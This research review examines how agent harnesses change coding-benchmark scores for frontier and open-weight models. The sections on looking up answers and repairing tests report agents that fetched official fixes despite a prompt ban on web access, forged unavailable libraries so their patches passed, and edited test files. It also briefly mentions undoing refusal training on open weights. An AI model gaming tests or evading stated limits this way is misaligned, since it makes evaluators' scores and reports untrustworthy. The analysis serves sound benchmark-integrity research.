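Existing harnesses may have scored alike because they all left out something the agents needed. Nearly half of the runs that scored zero produced working code that followed the rules but didn't make the application faster, usually because the agents had fixed the wrong part. Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in three runs on one hotel application. In the two failed runs, it read the code and attributed the delay to calls between services, but the main delay was in a shared database.

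The researchers then gave Claude Code a tool that measures where the time goes. On the hotel task, the agent used it to compare response times of 22.2 seconds and 10.8 milliseconds, found the database fault and scored 88.8. Across all 65 tasks, the average rose from 39.4 to 47.7, a larger gain than any model got from switching between the three harnesses. This result comes from one run on a closed model. The three earlier runs all scored between 37.9 and 40.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

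*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found less value in elaborate harnesses for machine-learning tasks, such as building a prediction model for a data competition. The paper compared its own simple harness, Malena, which runs one long OpenCode session with a few extra tools, with four published harnesses that add structure such as search trees and teams of agents. Every harness ran with the same models and hardware and had 24 hours per task. With strong models such as GLM-5.2, Malena matched or beat all four. One of the elaborate harnesses, MLEvolve, had a higher average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

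The strong models still needed a harness. In an earlier experiment, Brilliantov and colleagues compared agents that could read files and run code with a setup in which the model wrote a whole program in one reply and saw only error messages. Access to files and code had the largest effect in the study. It dramatically improved the results of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and also helped Gemma 4. These results are consistent with the ProgramBench gains, because Malena already has OpenCode's tools. They suggest that a strong model benefits from basic tools but gains little from extra coordination. On a set of 14 tasks, agents that ran in parallel and exchanged messages won medals on 33.3% of attempts, compared with 55.7% for a single agent.

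The clearest example of harness gains that shrink with stronger models on easy tasks but persist on harder ones comes from closed models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, then tested three harnesses: a plain loop, one that planned before acting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On GAIA's easiest level, the gap between the best and worst harness fell as predicted, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the next level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on the harness at least as much as the weakest.

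Those figures leave out attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers. If these attempts count as failures, the gaps on the harder level are 20, 10 and 14 points, and Opus 4.7 no longer has the largest gap. The plain loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of the gaps. GPT-5.5, from another developer, had a gap of only 6 points on the harder level, so strong models can differ widely in how much they depend on a harness, even on the same tasks.

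## Do gains for one fixed model level off as harnesses mature?

Even if a harness helps a strong model less than a weak one, the gain for each model may still grow every year as developers improve the harness. Testing this requires running one model with frozen weights on the same tasks in harnesses of different dates, rather than comparing models of different strength. In the most thorough such test on an open-weight model, scores showed no clear rise over about six months of harness releases, while token use rose by about 70%. Researchers have also rescored a few open models months after release, but most of those reruns changed more than the harness.

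### Thirty-five releases of one harness

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent that Alibaba built from Google's Gemini CLI. Alibaba published these releases, v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, between August 2025 and February 2026. Every release used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which the researchers ran on their own server, so no vendor could replace it partway through. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per attempt. Annotators had expected 45 of the tasks to take a person less than an hour.

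Scores averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend across releases (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). They ranged from 23% to 39%, and the highest came from v0.0.14, one of the earliest releases. Token use rose more clearly (rank correlation 0.743), from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

The flat score is weaker evidence than 3,500 attempts might suggest. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that their two runs agree closely enough to rule out chance as the cause of the ups and downs, but the runs had different outcomes on 12.3% of tasks, similar to the flip rates in other studies. With only 50 tasks, this disagreement gives each release's two-run average a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points by chance. The actual span was 16 points, which suggests that some releases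 were better than others.

The scores vary enough to hide a slow improvement. If the trend was linear, the correlation corresponds to a rise of about 3 points from the first release to the last, and the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 6 points or more. There could therefore have been a small gain, but one as large as SE-Agent's with DeepSeek-V3-0324 would have been obvious. The later releases may also have failed some tasks because of the ten-minute limit, since their attempts took more turns.

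### What changed between releases

The opening prompt, which includes the instructions and tool definitions, grew by about 8% over the period, and the agent took about 18% more turns. Since the harness resends the history at every turn, total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. Together, these changes would raise token use by about 50% (1.18² × 1.08 ≈ 1.5), so each turn probably also added more text.

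Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced some of the jumps to individual pull requests (proposed code changes). Version 0.1.5, released one day after v0.1.4, used 52% more tokens per task but still scored 26%. One pull request had rewritten the file-search tools, and another had changed how the harness formats tool output for the model. In v0.3.0, token use rose by 131% and the score from 26% to 33%. That release restructured the program's input and output and added support for other languages, which also lengthened the system prompt. The paper's discussion gives larger token increases for the same two releases, 139% and 182%, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

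The causes of the score changes are harder to establish. The paper links a drop at v0.5.0 to a change in the code that translates the model's tool calls, and the recovery at v0.5.1 partly to a five-line fix to the default sampling settings, which control how the model picks its next token. Both links are plausible because both changes affect every exchange with the model. However, the paper gives two different scores for v0.5.0, 27% and 32.5%. The 7-point recovery is also the largest rise between consecutive releases in the study, and a rise of about that size would be expected by chance somewhere among 34 transitions.

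The evidence on which harness components are risky is also inconclusive. Ben Sghaier and colleagues divided the harness into ten components and correlated changes in each with score, tokens and tool calls. They concluded that changes to context management and to the layer that communicates with the model carry the most risk. With nine measures of change per component and three outcomes, there are up to 270 correlations, of which about 13 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. They list five from their analysis of whole releases and six from their analysis of changes between releases. They describe their p-values as corrected for multiple tests, but the values match uncorrected ones for 35 releases.

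A simpler explanation for the lack of progress is that the project didn't measure progress. Qwen Code had more than 300 automated tests, but none of them ran the agent on a benchmark or limited its token use, so every change that increased token use passed. Developers also add features, such as support for more languages, for reasons other than benchmark scores.

*Sports Agent* (2026) reports a different pattern for a system that answers questions about sports data. The developers used records of failures to write each new version, and they scored all 30 versions on one fixed test set. Scores trended upward, and the last version was within 0.5 points of the best. Some updates still lowered the score, because a fix for one kind of failure could harm other tasks. The score measures the quality of answers in one application, so it is weak evidence about coding, but it suggests that a harness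 is more likely to keep improving when its developers test every version.

### A year of Claude Code and METR's comparisons

Two further checks use closed models. In the first, Liu and Han used two releases of Claude Code, one from 1 September 2025 and one about a year newer, to run Claude Opus 5 on their 45 hard SWE-bench tasks. The model passed 34 tasks with the old release and 36, 35 and 35 in three runs with the new one.

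The old release cost $0.73 per task, and the new one $1.51 to $1.83. Most of the difference probably comes from extended thinking, which the old release leaves off by default. The old release might have done slightly better with thinking on, which would make the year of development look even less valuable. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points. Claude Opus 5 is newer than the old release, so the test shows how well a new model works in an old harness. An older model might gain more from a new harness, because it would have had less training on long agent tasks.

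METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the other check in February 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before every step, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several copies propose actions and others rate them, then carries out only the highest-rated action.

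METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. When it repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the time horizon.

In earlier trials, METR saw no major improvement from Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 3.7 (April 2025) or Claude Opus 4, or from Codex on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Over most of a year, the product harnesses did not clearly outperform METR's simple ones. The model changed each time, so these trials do not track one fixed model.

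This may be partly because companies design these products for people who check in on the agent. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could moderately improve both product harnesses on its tasks.

### Open models scored again after release

The clearest sign of later progress would be an open model that scores higher months after release in a newer harness, with everything else the same. Three pairs of scores on SWE-bench Verified come close to this, but each has a complication:

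| Open-weight model | Earlier score | Later score | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.7% in OpenAI's own harness, August 2025 | 60.4% in Mavrin's harness, spring 2026 | Restarts after the context window overflowed |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.0% in mini-SWE-agent 1.17.1, December 2025 | 70.0% in mini-SWE-agent 2.0.0, February 2026 | Reasoning setting and temperature |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 31.6% in SWE-agent, a 2024 design | 54.8% in SE-Agent, August 2025 | About ten attempts per task |

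Mavrin closed the gap between public harnesses and OpenAI's private one for gpt-oss-20b. The new score's 95% interval, 56.2% to 64.8%, is compatible with either a small gain or a small loss relative to OpenAI's score. Anyone who had tried the model in a mismatched harness would have seen a large improvement in 2026, although the model had been capable of that score from the start.

The 10-point rise for DeepSeek V3.2 is too large to be run-to-run variation on 500 tasks, but the harness may not have caused it. Tabbit's *DeepSeek V3.2 Coding Agent Results on the SWE-bench Leaderboard* (2026) lists the earlier entry as "Reasoner", at $0.03 per task, and the later one as "high", at $0.45. The fifteenfold increase in cost suggests that the model reasoned at much greater length or took many more steps. Tabbit is a browser company, and its summary could not be rechecked against the leaderboard.

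Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracts commands from the model's text and sets the temperature to 0, while version 2 uses tool calls and leaves the temperature at the provider's default. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. They don't tune the harness for higher scores, so successive versions aren't meant to show progress in harness design.

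The leaderboard still has one advantage over developers' own announcements, because its maintainers ran the new round of tests themselves (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). If they also reran a few frozen open models at unchanged settings with each new harness version, the leaderboard would show how much the harness had added.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 is the only model in the table with a large gain from a newer harness. SE-Agent revises and combines whole attempts, which differs from the gradual changes in Qwen Code.

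### What a plateau would look like

If harness gains for one model had levelled off, new harnesses would beat the best older one by no more than the normal variation between reruns. Gains for GPT-4o, a closed model, nearly levelled off on SWE-bench Verified. Its best score among the 2024 harnesses in the survey by Guo and colleagues was 38.8%, over 15 points above SWE-agent, and SE-Agent added less than 2 points the following year. DeepSeek-V3-0324 gained about twice as much from SWE-Search to SE-Agent as from SWE-agent to SWE-Search, so its gains had not levelled off by the end of that series.

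The relevant score at any date is the best so far, because users can go back to an old release if a new one is worse. But the best of many scores is partly luck. If all 35 releases of Qwen Code were equally good, the highest score would still be about 5 points above their true level. Rerunning the best release before comparing it with a newer harness would remove this advantage. A non-significant difference doesn't show a plateau unless the interval around it is narrow enough to exclude a gain that would matter, as Liu and Han's intervals were for many pairs of harnesses.

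A second test counts the tasks that the model has solved in any harness. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard similarly uses the share of tasks solved by at least one agent as a sign of how saturated the benchmark is. A new harness extends the range of problems a frozen model can handle if it lets the model solve tasks not yet counted, but adds only reliability if the model solves the same tasks as before.

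The list of solved tasks also grows when the same harness runs again, so the gain from adding harnesses should be compared with the gain from reruns. Retrying Devstral 2 in one harness added about as large a share of tasks as combining all six harnesses in *Pairing Matters* added to the best one alone. The models and tasks differ, but there is no sign yet that switching harnesses solves many tasks that retrying would miss.

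The growth of the list can also give a rough estimate of how much remains. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f₁ tasks passed in exactly one run and f₂ tasks passed in exactly two, the number of further tasks within reach is at least about

f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose ten harnesses together solve 60 of 100 tasks, with 12 tasks solved by only one harness and 8 by exactly two. The estimated number of additional tasks that the model could solve with other harnesses is 12²/(2 × 8) = 9. About 69 tasks would then be within the model's reach, and 31 would be beyond it. The estimate assumes that future harnesses resemble the ones already tried, so a new type of harness could change it.

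Liu and Han's task records show that such a count can miss solvable tasks. In their first runs, six models and their harnesses together passed 37 of the 45 hard tasks, and no combination passed the other eight. Claude Opus 5.5 later passed 38 tasks in OpenCode, so at least one of those eight was solvable. Any single open model can probably solve far fewer than 37, because that count includes every task the other models solved.

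### Do the weights set a ceiling?

One argument for a ceiling is that a harness can keep an agent working without making its work correct. The agent in Qwen Code produced a patch on 52% to 94% of tasks, depending on the release, but a correct patch on only 23% to 39%. Failed attempts used about 698,000 tokens on average, compared with 259,000 for successful ones, so most of the extra computation probably went to tasks that the model could not solve.

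Longer tasks don't necessarily leave more room for gains, at least from extra effort of the same kind. In *LoopsBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, allowing three attempts instead of one in the same harness added only 0.9 to 1.8 points for each of the twelve models. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, went from solving no tasks to solving 0.9%. In *SWE-CI* (2026), agents maintain a code project over up to 20 turns. The weaker models tended to use all their turns without meeting the requirements, while the stronger ones finished early.

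However, several gains on open models came from changing what the agent could do rather than just giving it more attempts or turns. Examples include SE-Agent's combining of attempts and the task-specific subagents in *Beyond the Model*. These gains came when somebody added a new method, so a flat stretch between additions could look like a ceiling. The Qwen Code study may have covered such a stretch, and its short repair tasks gave features such as context management little opportunity to help.

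METR's comparison suggests that these features may not help much on longer work. Claude Code has subagents and a to-do list, but it did no better than ReAct on a set of tasks that includes many long ones. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model's habit of ticking off items made it less likely to start again. In another task that limited queries, the agent used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

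Later harness improvements may also fail to help a frozen model because developers design new harnesses for new models. Changes to default settings, tool formats and prompts can suit a newer model better, so the latest release of a product may not be the best harness for an older model. Automated search avoids this problem by adapting the harness to the old model, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it improved little on mini-SWE-agent.

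## Do the gains hold on cleaner benchmarks, other models and other tasks?

A higher benchmark score shows that a harness made an agent more capable only if the agent worked out the answers itself. The gain is useful beyond that benchmark only if it carries over to other models and tasks. Many harness gains don't meet both conditions. With web access, agents running some open models copied the published fix in most attempts. Some fine-tuned models gain much more than their base models from the harness they trained in. There is less evidence from other kinds of task, and much of it comes from closed models.

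### Looking up the answer

The official fix for every SWE-bench task is on a public web page. An agent with internet access may need only the project's name and a few words from the bug report to find it. A harness that makes the search easier can score higher even if the agent is no better at repairing code.

Liu and Han checked how often this happened in their early runs, which banned web access only in the prompt. They searched the tool calls of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models for signs of the fix, such as a pull request's list of changes. In 312 attempts (71%), the agent had fetched the fix, and in 310 of those it then edited a file. Of the scored attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The Claude models fetched it in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs and blocked web access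 at the network level.

Web access can create a false harness gain if one harness has better access than the other. Some harnesses run their web tools outside the agent's container, so blocking the container's network does not stop them, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* had to disable them separately. With only a network block, a product harness with such a tool could still find the fix, while a minimal harness could not. Web access can also hide a real difference when both harnesses have it, because two agents that copy the same fix will both pass.

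Copying raises a score by less than the number of copied solutions, since the model could have solved some of those tasks anyway. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model copied official solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the 731 public tasks, more than most of the harness gaps measured on open models. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

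Agents can still cheat when the internet is blocked. When they could not download a software library, they sometimes forged one. The open-weight model Inkling and the closed Claude Opus 5 both did this, and their solutions passed in the container where the agent had worked but failed in a clean one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* now grades each patch a second time on a fresh copy of the project. Its comparison of three harnesses on open models skipped this step, so those scores may include a few passes that relied on forged libraries.

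### Repairing the tests

Faulty tests distort scores too. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken.

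The *SWE-Bench Pro V2* team reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and dropped 89. It used language models to look for mismatches between the instructions and the tests, and to judge whether the agent or the task was to blame for failed attempts. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking every suspected fault. After an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

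| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or the container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

One task was to list the applications on a Mac, including some whose details the program could not read. The instruction led agents to report the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task with this instruction. Once the instruction mentioned removing the ".app" ending, all five systems the team tested solved it.

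The total of 480 repaired or dropped tasks is higher than the number of wrong grades. Most of the 228 repairs in the first row changed only the grading files, for example by running the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. The 15 "other" repairs reworded instructions or added detail without fixing a defect.

Some published harness gains may depend on grader faults like this one. The old grader could not apply the hidden tests if the agent had edited the same test files, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 attempts this way. The repaired grader restores those files first, which eliminated the problem. TRIAGE's gains with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on another benchmark came largely from teaching the agent to leave test files alone. With a grader that restores the files, the original harness would probably have passed many of the same tasks, so the gain would have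 been smaller.

Faulty tasks can also hide gains, because no harness can help a model pass a test that rejects every reasonable solution. On the repaired tasks, the choice of harness still changed Inkling's score by 7.5 points, but it changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than 2.

### Did Qwen3.6-27B reach 90%?

Sukhareva (2026), in *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*, describes an independent researcher who reportedly got 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified by running Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model, in Claude Code. Alibaba's own score was 77.2%, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* gives a similar figure, 76.2%, for the model in a different harness.

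The network setting and the number of attempts per task for the 90.0% run are unconfirmed, and no replication is known. The claimed gain is 12.8 points, or 64 more tasks solved, which is more than half the number the model failed in Alibaba's test.

Claude Code alone is unlikely to explain a rise of this size. In Liu and Han's offline runs, the closely related models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B scored 1 to 2 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. A second attempt does not add enough either, since Qwen3.6-27B solved 80.5% of tasks at least once in two attempts in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*.

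Web access could produce such a score by itself. Suppose that 71% of attempts fetch the official fix and 96% of these pass, while the others pass 71% of the time, as in Liu and Han's early runs. The expected score is then

0.71 × 0.96 + 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.89

This is a rough estimate, because their runs mixed several models and the calculation treats every attempt that did not fetch the fix as offline. It shows that looking up fixes would be enough to reach about 90%, but it does not show that the agent in this run looked them up.

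The faulty tests are another reason for doubt. A score of 90.0% means the agent passed 450 of 500 tasks. If about 82 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, only about 418 are sound, so the agent must have passed at least about 32 of the faulty ones. A solution that wasn't copied can pass a faulty test if it resembles the official fix, but a copied fix passes much more reliably.

Other high scores for open models need the same caution. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* appears to list NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B at 93.6% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, and Qwen3.8-27B at 94% in OpenCode. In Liu and Han's offline runs, Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode passed 329 of 490 tasks, or 67%. Fan and colleagues measured 44.0% for the 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3 in their own harness. Red Hat's network setting and number of tasks are unconfirmed, so the gaps could come from leaked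 fixes, an easier sample or something else.

Evidence for a harness effect on Qwen3.6-27B is better, though the effect is smaller. Sukhareva describes a developer who tried to reproduce Alibaba's 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro and got about 28% with an agent that had only a command line. Adding a tool that replaces one piece of text with another raised the score to 50.7%, close to the 51.4% in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. The new tool recovered nearly all of Alibaba's published score without exceeding it, as Mavrin's harness did for gpt-oss-20b.

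### Models that trained in one harness

Developers often fine-tune open coding models on records of successful attempts, and most public collections of these records come from OpenHands. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested whether such models work equally well in other harnesses. They ran four fine-tuned models and two base models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, with a limit of 100 turns. Some of the OpenHands scores, including those of all four fine-tuned models, come from earlier reports. Each score covers one attempt per task.

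| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 21.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 13.6 |
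| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% | 29.3 |

Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, which is the often-quoted loss. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B dropped even further in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls and most attempts contained no usable action. A small change to the harness might fix this formatting fault.

Fine-tuning did not generally make the models worse in unfamiliar harnesses. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B beat its base model in all four harnesses, by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The "loss" outside the training harness is therefore mostly a smaller gain over the base model.

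Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the differences between harnesses come from fine-tuning, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But the base Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its score than the three models fine-tuned from it. It kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while they kept 31% to 71%. Weak models may do badly in a minimal harness, with fine-tuning adding to the difference.

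A harness can look like a major advance when it is tested on a model that was trained in it. Changing only the harness, from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands, raises Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B's score by 29.3 points and its base model's score by 11.2. The remaining 18 points come from the match between the harness and the training, and the model would lose them in another harness, however well designed. A harness comparison on a fine-tuned model should therefore include its base model, or at least a model from another developer.

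Training on a mixture of formats only partly helps. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but its score was about half as high in OpenCode and less than a third as high in mini-SWE-agent.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the gap to planning. Some harnesses have a separate planning phase, while others shape the work indirectly, for example through the size of each step and the response to a failed command. To test the effect of a written plan, they ran the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code and changed only the source of the plan. The model scored 42.8% without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, 49.2% with one from the much larger open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, and 57.8% with one from the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5.

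Only the 5.4-point gain from the model's own plan comes from the harness alone, and it is near the limit of what single runs on 500 tasks can detect. The gains from the other plans also depend on the abilities of a second model. The planning phase allowed up to 500 extra turns for reading the code, so part of any gain may come from more exploration. The experiment shows that a better plan helps, but it doesn't show that missing plans caused the drops in the table.

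They also fine-tuned the same model on 576 successful attempts made in Claude Code, each with an explicit plan. When tested without a plan, its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues present this as evidence that planning skill carries over between harnesses. But the gains outside Claude Code are small enough to be noise, and the largest gain was again in the harness used for training. The fine-tuned model scored 54.6% in a newer release of Claude Code and 52.8% in the one used for training, a difference well within run-to-run variation.

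In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka says it is fairly safe to assume that developers who also make a harness optimise their models for it first. This does not always produce a visible advantage. In Liu and Han's test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line harness and 19 to 23 in the three general harnesses. Sukhareva reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its developer's harness and 85.0% in a test by the company Artificial Analysis, a gap of about three tasks.

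A gain from general rules is more likely to carry over, as Lewis's context-management package did to three models it was not tuned on.

### Other kinds of task

Gains on one coding benchmark do not reliably appear on another. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares scores from a single harness with the scores that Alibaba published for its open-weight models. The table gives the difference in points:

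| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | +1.1 | +13.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | −3.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −1.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.5 | −2.8 | −2.7 |

The harness beat the published score by a wide margin twice, for different models on different benchmarks. Qwen3-Coder-Next's 13.5-point gain on SWE-bench Pro suggests far larger gains than the harness achieved elsewhere. The cause of that gain is uncertain, since settings other than the harness may have differed and the SWE-bench Pro tasks had not yet been repaired. The Terminal-Bench runs are labeled "unconstrained", so looser limits may have contributed to the 9.2-point gain there.

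Outside programming, the most direct evidence on open models is mixed. The harness hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Liu and Han's spreadsheet tasks, while most open models in Harness-Bench varied by 5 to 10 points across harnesses on office-style work. The harness can also change which model is least affected by harmless rewording of a task. Liu and Han cite work by Mahmud and colleagues in which this was one model in mini-SWE-agent and another in OpenCode.

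Starace's GAIA comparison tested only closed models. He pre-registered his predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable comparison afterwards. According to Liu and Han, he found a statistically significant interaction between harness and model, so the benefit of a harness depended on the model. That agrees with the results for open models on coding tasks.

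The widest same-model gaps also come from closed models. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on nine benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified Mini. Zhang and colleagues compare that benchmark's results for two harnesses, SWE-agent and HAL Generalist, which handles many kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

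Gaps this large are far beyond run-to-run variation, but they mostly show how much a general harness lowers scores on bug repair. They do not mean a better coding harness would add another 34 points to SWE-agent's score. The largest figure Zhang and colleagues report for an open model is 15 points, for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the choice among similarly strong models. One of their main examples is SWE-Bench Pro, where six leading models in the same harness spanned 4.9 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of harness. This compares the spread among six models with the gain from one harness change on one closed model. The scores also predate the benchmark's repair, so leaked solutions may have affected them.

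On Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, the scores that Liu and Han cite varied more across models than across harnesses, with a range of 16.8 points for twelve models and 4.9 for five harnesses. Part of this difference arises because the benchmark tested more models than harnesses. If scores follow a bell curve, twelve typically span about 3.3 standard deviations and five about 2.3. After adjusting for this, models varied about 2.5 times as much as harnesses, down from 3.4 times in the raw figures.

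Run-to-run noise also widens both ranges and accounts for a larger share of the smaller one. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 7.2 points across three harnesses, but the benchmark's developers ran each model-harness pairing only once, so it is unclear how much of that variation was noise.

These results do not refute Zhang and colleagues' claim, which covers only models of similar strength, because the twelve models may differ widely in strength. They propose testing the claim by running several comparable models in several harnesses on long tasks. MicroPerf-Bench comes close to this design, and there the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness.

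## What does a score at release say about later capability?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. They can also run the model in a better harness. Developers decide whether to release a model based on scores from before the release, so it matters how much later harnesses can raise them. With DeepSeek-V3-0324, SE-Agent scored 15 points higher than the best earlier harness, while half a year of Qwen Code releases didn't measurably raise Qwen3-Next's score.

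### Converting a gain into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic treatment of the subject. It reviews published techniques that improve a model after its main training run, including prompts, tools, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning.

Each technique came with its own benchmark, and 5 points on one benchmark can be worth more than 5 on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores p, and the same model with the technique scores p*. If a plain model would need training compute C′ to reach p*, then

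compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a model with a better prompt does as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could usually estimate only a minimum gain. When a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, the gain was at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's.

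Their main estimate for a harness is for LATS, which, like SWE-Search, searches a tree of possible actions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also needed about 80 times as much computation per problem, because it tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option.

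The figure for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, is much less reliable. LATS scored 71 and the plain ReAct loop scored 32, a gain of 39 points. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points with ten times the compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, 39 points is equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because the trend line is based on two models.

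They could not calculate a gain for most other harnesses. A bare model cannot browse the web or run a program, so no amount of training compute C′ would let it match a model with a harness on tasks that require these abilities. A high gain can also mean only that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. They suggested comparing two agent harnesses on the same tasks, as harness swaps now do.

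AISI cites research that equates the gains from elicitation with those from using five to twenty times the training compute (*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*). Davidson and colleagues similarly found that most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. But many of those techniques involved fine-tuning, and the LATS figure on HumanEval compares an agent with a model that had no agent harness. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much a new harness improves a model that developers already tested as an agent.

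### What later measurements support

Experiments that swap harnesses provide the scores needed for such a calculation, but not the training compute. For example, Qwen2.5-72B with SWE-Search solved one more task than GPT-4o did in a simpler harness. This resembles the LATS comparison, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so its ratio to Qwen2.5-72B's is unknown.

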